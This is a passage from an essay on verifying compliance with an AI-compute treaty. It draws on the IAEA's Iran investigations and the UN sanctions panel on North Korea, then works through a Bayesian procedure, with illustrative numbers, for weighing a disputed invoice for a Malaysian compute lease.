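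The agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to nuclear weapons before the end of 2003, and that some activities took place later. Its head said in a published statement to the board that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. In 2011 the agency had said that some activities might still be continuing, but it now had no credible indications of such work after 2009. The intelligence had therefore been a better guide to the old programme than to Iran's recent conduct. The board then closed its consideration of the matter.

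### The archive and the findings of 2025

In January 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented some of them on television that April. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not immediately change its conclusions, and repeated its main findings from 2015 in a statement (IAEA, 2018).

Israel, a hostile state, had stolen this evidence and released it while campaigning against the nuclear deal, so it would have done badly in most of the ICJ's tests. But the agency could still use it to choose where to inspect. In 2019 inspectors took samples at Turquzabad, a site in Tehran that Netanyahu had named publicly, and found particles of processed uranium. After months of refusals, Iran let them take samples at two other places in 2020, and they found uranium there too. Israel's documents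 had led inspectors to the sites, but the agency's own samples supported its later findings.

The IAEA's board asked for a full assessment in November 2024. The resulting report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (31 May 2025), concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that three of the four sites investigated had belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear program" that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had kept material or contaminated equipment from the programme at the fourth site, Turquzabad, until 2018. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that the agency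 had not previously said the four sites were directly connected.

Iran replied that its security services had found further signs of "sabotage and/or malicious act" behind the contamination, and questioned the agency's impartiality. Sabotage could explain some particles, but it does not explain well why contamination appeared at several sites and agreed with documents and other evidence about what had happened there.

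On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against. The agency had more evidence of its own than in 2011, yet it lost China's support. One explanation is that the board was now making a formal finding instead of asking for dialogue. But relations among the major powers had also deteriorated, and two votes are too few to separate these causes.

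Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel had prepared its attack well before the vote, but Iran blamed the agency for giving Israel a pretext and suspended cooperation in July. Iran had already warned that the agency "shouldn't expect continued constructive cooperation", according to Iran International. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections. The IAEA (2026) recounts that on 7 November it had to remind Iran that it still had to submit a report on the bombed facilities and their nuclear material. The Express Tribune's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* describes a later report in which the agency still urged Iran to open all its nuclear sites.

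A treaty body has to consider the consequences of a finding as well as whether it is correct. China could respond to a finding about the Malaysian lease by stopping its provider reports, and the body would then know less about the next lease.

### The UN panel on North Korea

The Security Council set up a Panel of Experts in 2009 to monitor its sanctions on North Korea. The panel eventually had eight experts, including one from each of the council's five permanent members. It could not enter North Korea or compel anyone to answer, so it wrote to governments, banks, shipping companies and manufacturers. Under UN standards, it was supposed to seek independent confirmation and give those it accused a chance to reply.

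The panel's 2017 report on a company called Glocom shows how it could use business records. In 2016 a state intercepted military radios on their way from China to Eritrea. The panel traced them to Glocom, which presented itself as a Malaysian company, and found that a North Korean firm was running it through bank accounts, agents and front companies, mainly in China and Malaysia. The panel could compare the radios with labels, company registers and financial records from different places. Leased computing time leaves no physical object to examine, but payment records and company registers could help identify the customer behind a shell company.

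The panel's methods could not make governments agree. In July 2018 the United States told the council's sanctions committee that tankers had delivered fuel to North Korea at least 89 times in five months. If the tankers were about 90% full, North Korea had received nearly three times its annual limit. China and Russia asked for more information and blocked the American request to declare the limit exceeded. They had reason to question the assumed cargoes, which resemble the assumed utilisation in an estimate of training compute. But they could also ask for more information to avoid a decision, since neither had to say what evidence would be enough.

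Governments interfered with the panel's reports too. China blocked publication of one in 2011. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the panel to remove evidence of Russian violations, and then blocked the amended version.

Russia ended the panel in 2024 by vetoing the annual renewal of its mandate on 28 March. Thirteen Security Council members voted for renewal, and China abstained. By then Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, and the panel had been investigating the trade. Shortly before the mandate expired on 30 April, experts from the panel reported that debris from a missile fired at the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv was North Korean.

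In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, whose work Russia cannot veto. Its May 2025 report covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Its October 2025 report, on North Korean cybercrime, used data from cybersecurity companies and firms that trace cryptocurrency.

But Russia and North Korea deny that the group has any legitimacy, and North Korea called it a political tool of the West. Its members are the United States and its partners, so a critic can dismiss its findings without discussing the data. The sanctions remain in force, and the group's reports may still help governments and companies that want to enforce them, but the reports are unlikely to persuade a government that doubted the evidence because of who supplied it.

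A treaty on AI compute should avoid both weaknesses. It could give its analysts a permanent mandate, so that no member could shut them down by blocking a renewal. It could also let them publish a technical assessment before the council votes. China and the United States could still reject the assessment, but they would have to do so publicly.

### A procedure for weighing a record

If Washington submits the Malaysian invoice, the analysts should first check that it came from the provider's billing system and that nobody altered it on the way. A customer's signature, an earlier hash, or a list of everyone who had handled the file would help. These checks establish only that the provider produced the record, since a genuine invoice can name the wrong customer.

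The analysts should then ask who chose this record and how many others it was chosen from. Washington should describe the order it gave the provider, the leases it examined and anything it removed. If it refuses, the analysts need not reject the invoice, but they should assume it is the most incriminating item in a larger set.

Next, they should demand the full series of records. For the Malaysian lease, this means every entry for the customer and all the data centre's leases over the same 90 days, with codes replacing the names of unrelated tenants. Cancelled orders and refunds are especially important, because if the provider billed the Shanghai company for 10,000 chips and refunded the money a week later, the genuine original invoice would appear to support a false accusation.

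The analysts also need a source that neither Washington nor the provider controls. For a lease in Malaysia, several such sources are available, but they differ in how independent they are and in what they can establish.

| Source | Does it depend on the provider? | Could it identify the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's Malaysian tax return | Yes | Possibly |
| Payment records at a Malaysian bank | No | It could identify the payer |
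| The electricity company's meter | No | No |
| Border records of visiting engineers | No | Sometimes |
| The Shanghai company's Chinese tax filing | No | Yes, but only China can supply it |

Malaysia could use border records to check whether employees of the Shanghai company had visited while the lease was running. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported a trip of this kind, in which four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each, carrying data to train an AI model on rented machines.

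China should then see the invoice itself, not a summary, and have a chance to reply. Otherwise it could complain, as Iran could, that nobody had let it examine the alleged forgery. The analysts should judge the reply by the same tests as the accusation. A bare denial is weak evidence, because China might issue one whether or not the lease was real. Accounts, payment records and access to the company's staff would deserve much more weight. If China didn't reply, that would not prove a breach, but it would leave the other evidence unanswered.

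Finally, the treaty body has to decide whether it has enough for a confidential question, an inspection or a finding. It should require more certainty as the cost of a mistake rises. A simple rule is to act when the probability of a breach is greater than:

cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly failing to act)

The cost ratios in this table are illustrative.

| Action | Cost of acting wrongly : cost of wrongly failing to act | Minimum probability |
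|---|---|---|
| Confidential question | 1 : 3 | 25% |
| Inspection of the site or the companies' books | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Formal finding of a breach | 19 : 1 | 95% |

Judges do not normally put numbers on their standards, and governments would disagree about these ratios. Writing the ratios down would at least show whether governments disagreed about the evidence or about how much harm a wrong finding would do.

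### The Malaysian lease in probabilities

The analysts can combine the evidence with Bayes' rule, a standard formula for revising a probability. It works with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. Here the accusation is that the lease existed and China should have declared it but did not. The inputs below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often governments omit leases or how often provider records are misleading.

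Suppose the analysts start with a 20% probability of a breach, which is odds of 0.25. If the breach is real, they think there is a 90% chance that a record like this would turn up. If it is not, they put the chance at 5%, to allow for clerical errors and refunds. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, so:

0.25 × 18 = 4.5, and 4.5 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 82%

This assumes that Washington had only one lease to show. Suppose instead that it examined seven innocent leases and submitted the worst-looking one. If each had a 5% chance of producing a misleading record, the chance that at least one did is 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.90 ÷ 0.30 = 3:

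0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and 0.75 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 43%

Possible fabrication has a similar effect. If there were a one-in-four chance that somebody would invent a record of the lease when there was no lease, the ratio would again be about 3. The same genuine-looking invoice therefore supports an inspection if the analysts trust how Washington chose it, but only a confidential question if they don't.

Now suppose Malaysia searches its banks' records and finds a payment from the Shanghai company to the provider that matches the invoice. The analysts think such a search would succeed half the time if the breach were real and 5% of the time if it were not, which gives a ratio of 10:

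0.75 × 10 = 7.5, and 7.5 ÷ 8.5 ≈ 88%

The combined evidence is now stronger than a fully trusted invoice would have been. If the search had found nothing, the analysts should have lowered the probability from 43% to about 28%.

The analysts may multiply the ratios only because the bank's record does not depend on the provider's. If Malaysia had forwarded a copy of the report that the provider had filed there, the copy would exist whether the original was true or false, so its ratio would be 1 once the analysts had the original, and the probability would stay at 43%. Counting the source twice would give odds of 0.25 × 3 × 3 = 2.25, or a probability of 69%, and might send inspectors to Malaysia even though the copy added no evidence. Malaysia's record would be only partly independent if its officials had searched for the payment under American pressure, or had asked the provider which payment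 to look for.

Council members would probably disagree about the starting probability as well, and the next table shows how much this matters.

| Starting probability | Invoice, fully trusted | Invoice, allowing for selection | Invoice with selection, plus the bank record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 14% | 61% |
| 20% | 82% | 43% | 88% |
| 50% | 95% | 75% | 97% |

With the invoice alone, a government that trusted China would see little reason even to ask a question, while one that distrusted China would want an inspection. With the bank record added, governments at all three starting points would have reason to inspect, but only the most suspicious would have enough to support a finding. A second source can therefore lead governments to agree on what to do next while they still disagree about what happened.

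At a probability of 88%, the treaty body should ask to examine the Shanghai company's accounts. An entry for the lease would almost settle whether China's declaration was false, because the evidence against it would then come from China. But the entry would not show that Beijing had meant to deceive. If the analysts thought it equally likely that Beijing had concealed the lease or that the company had hidden it from the government, the probability of deliberate concealment by Beijing would be only about 44%.
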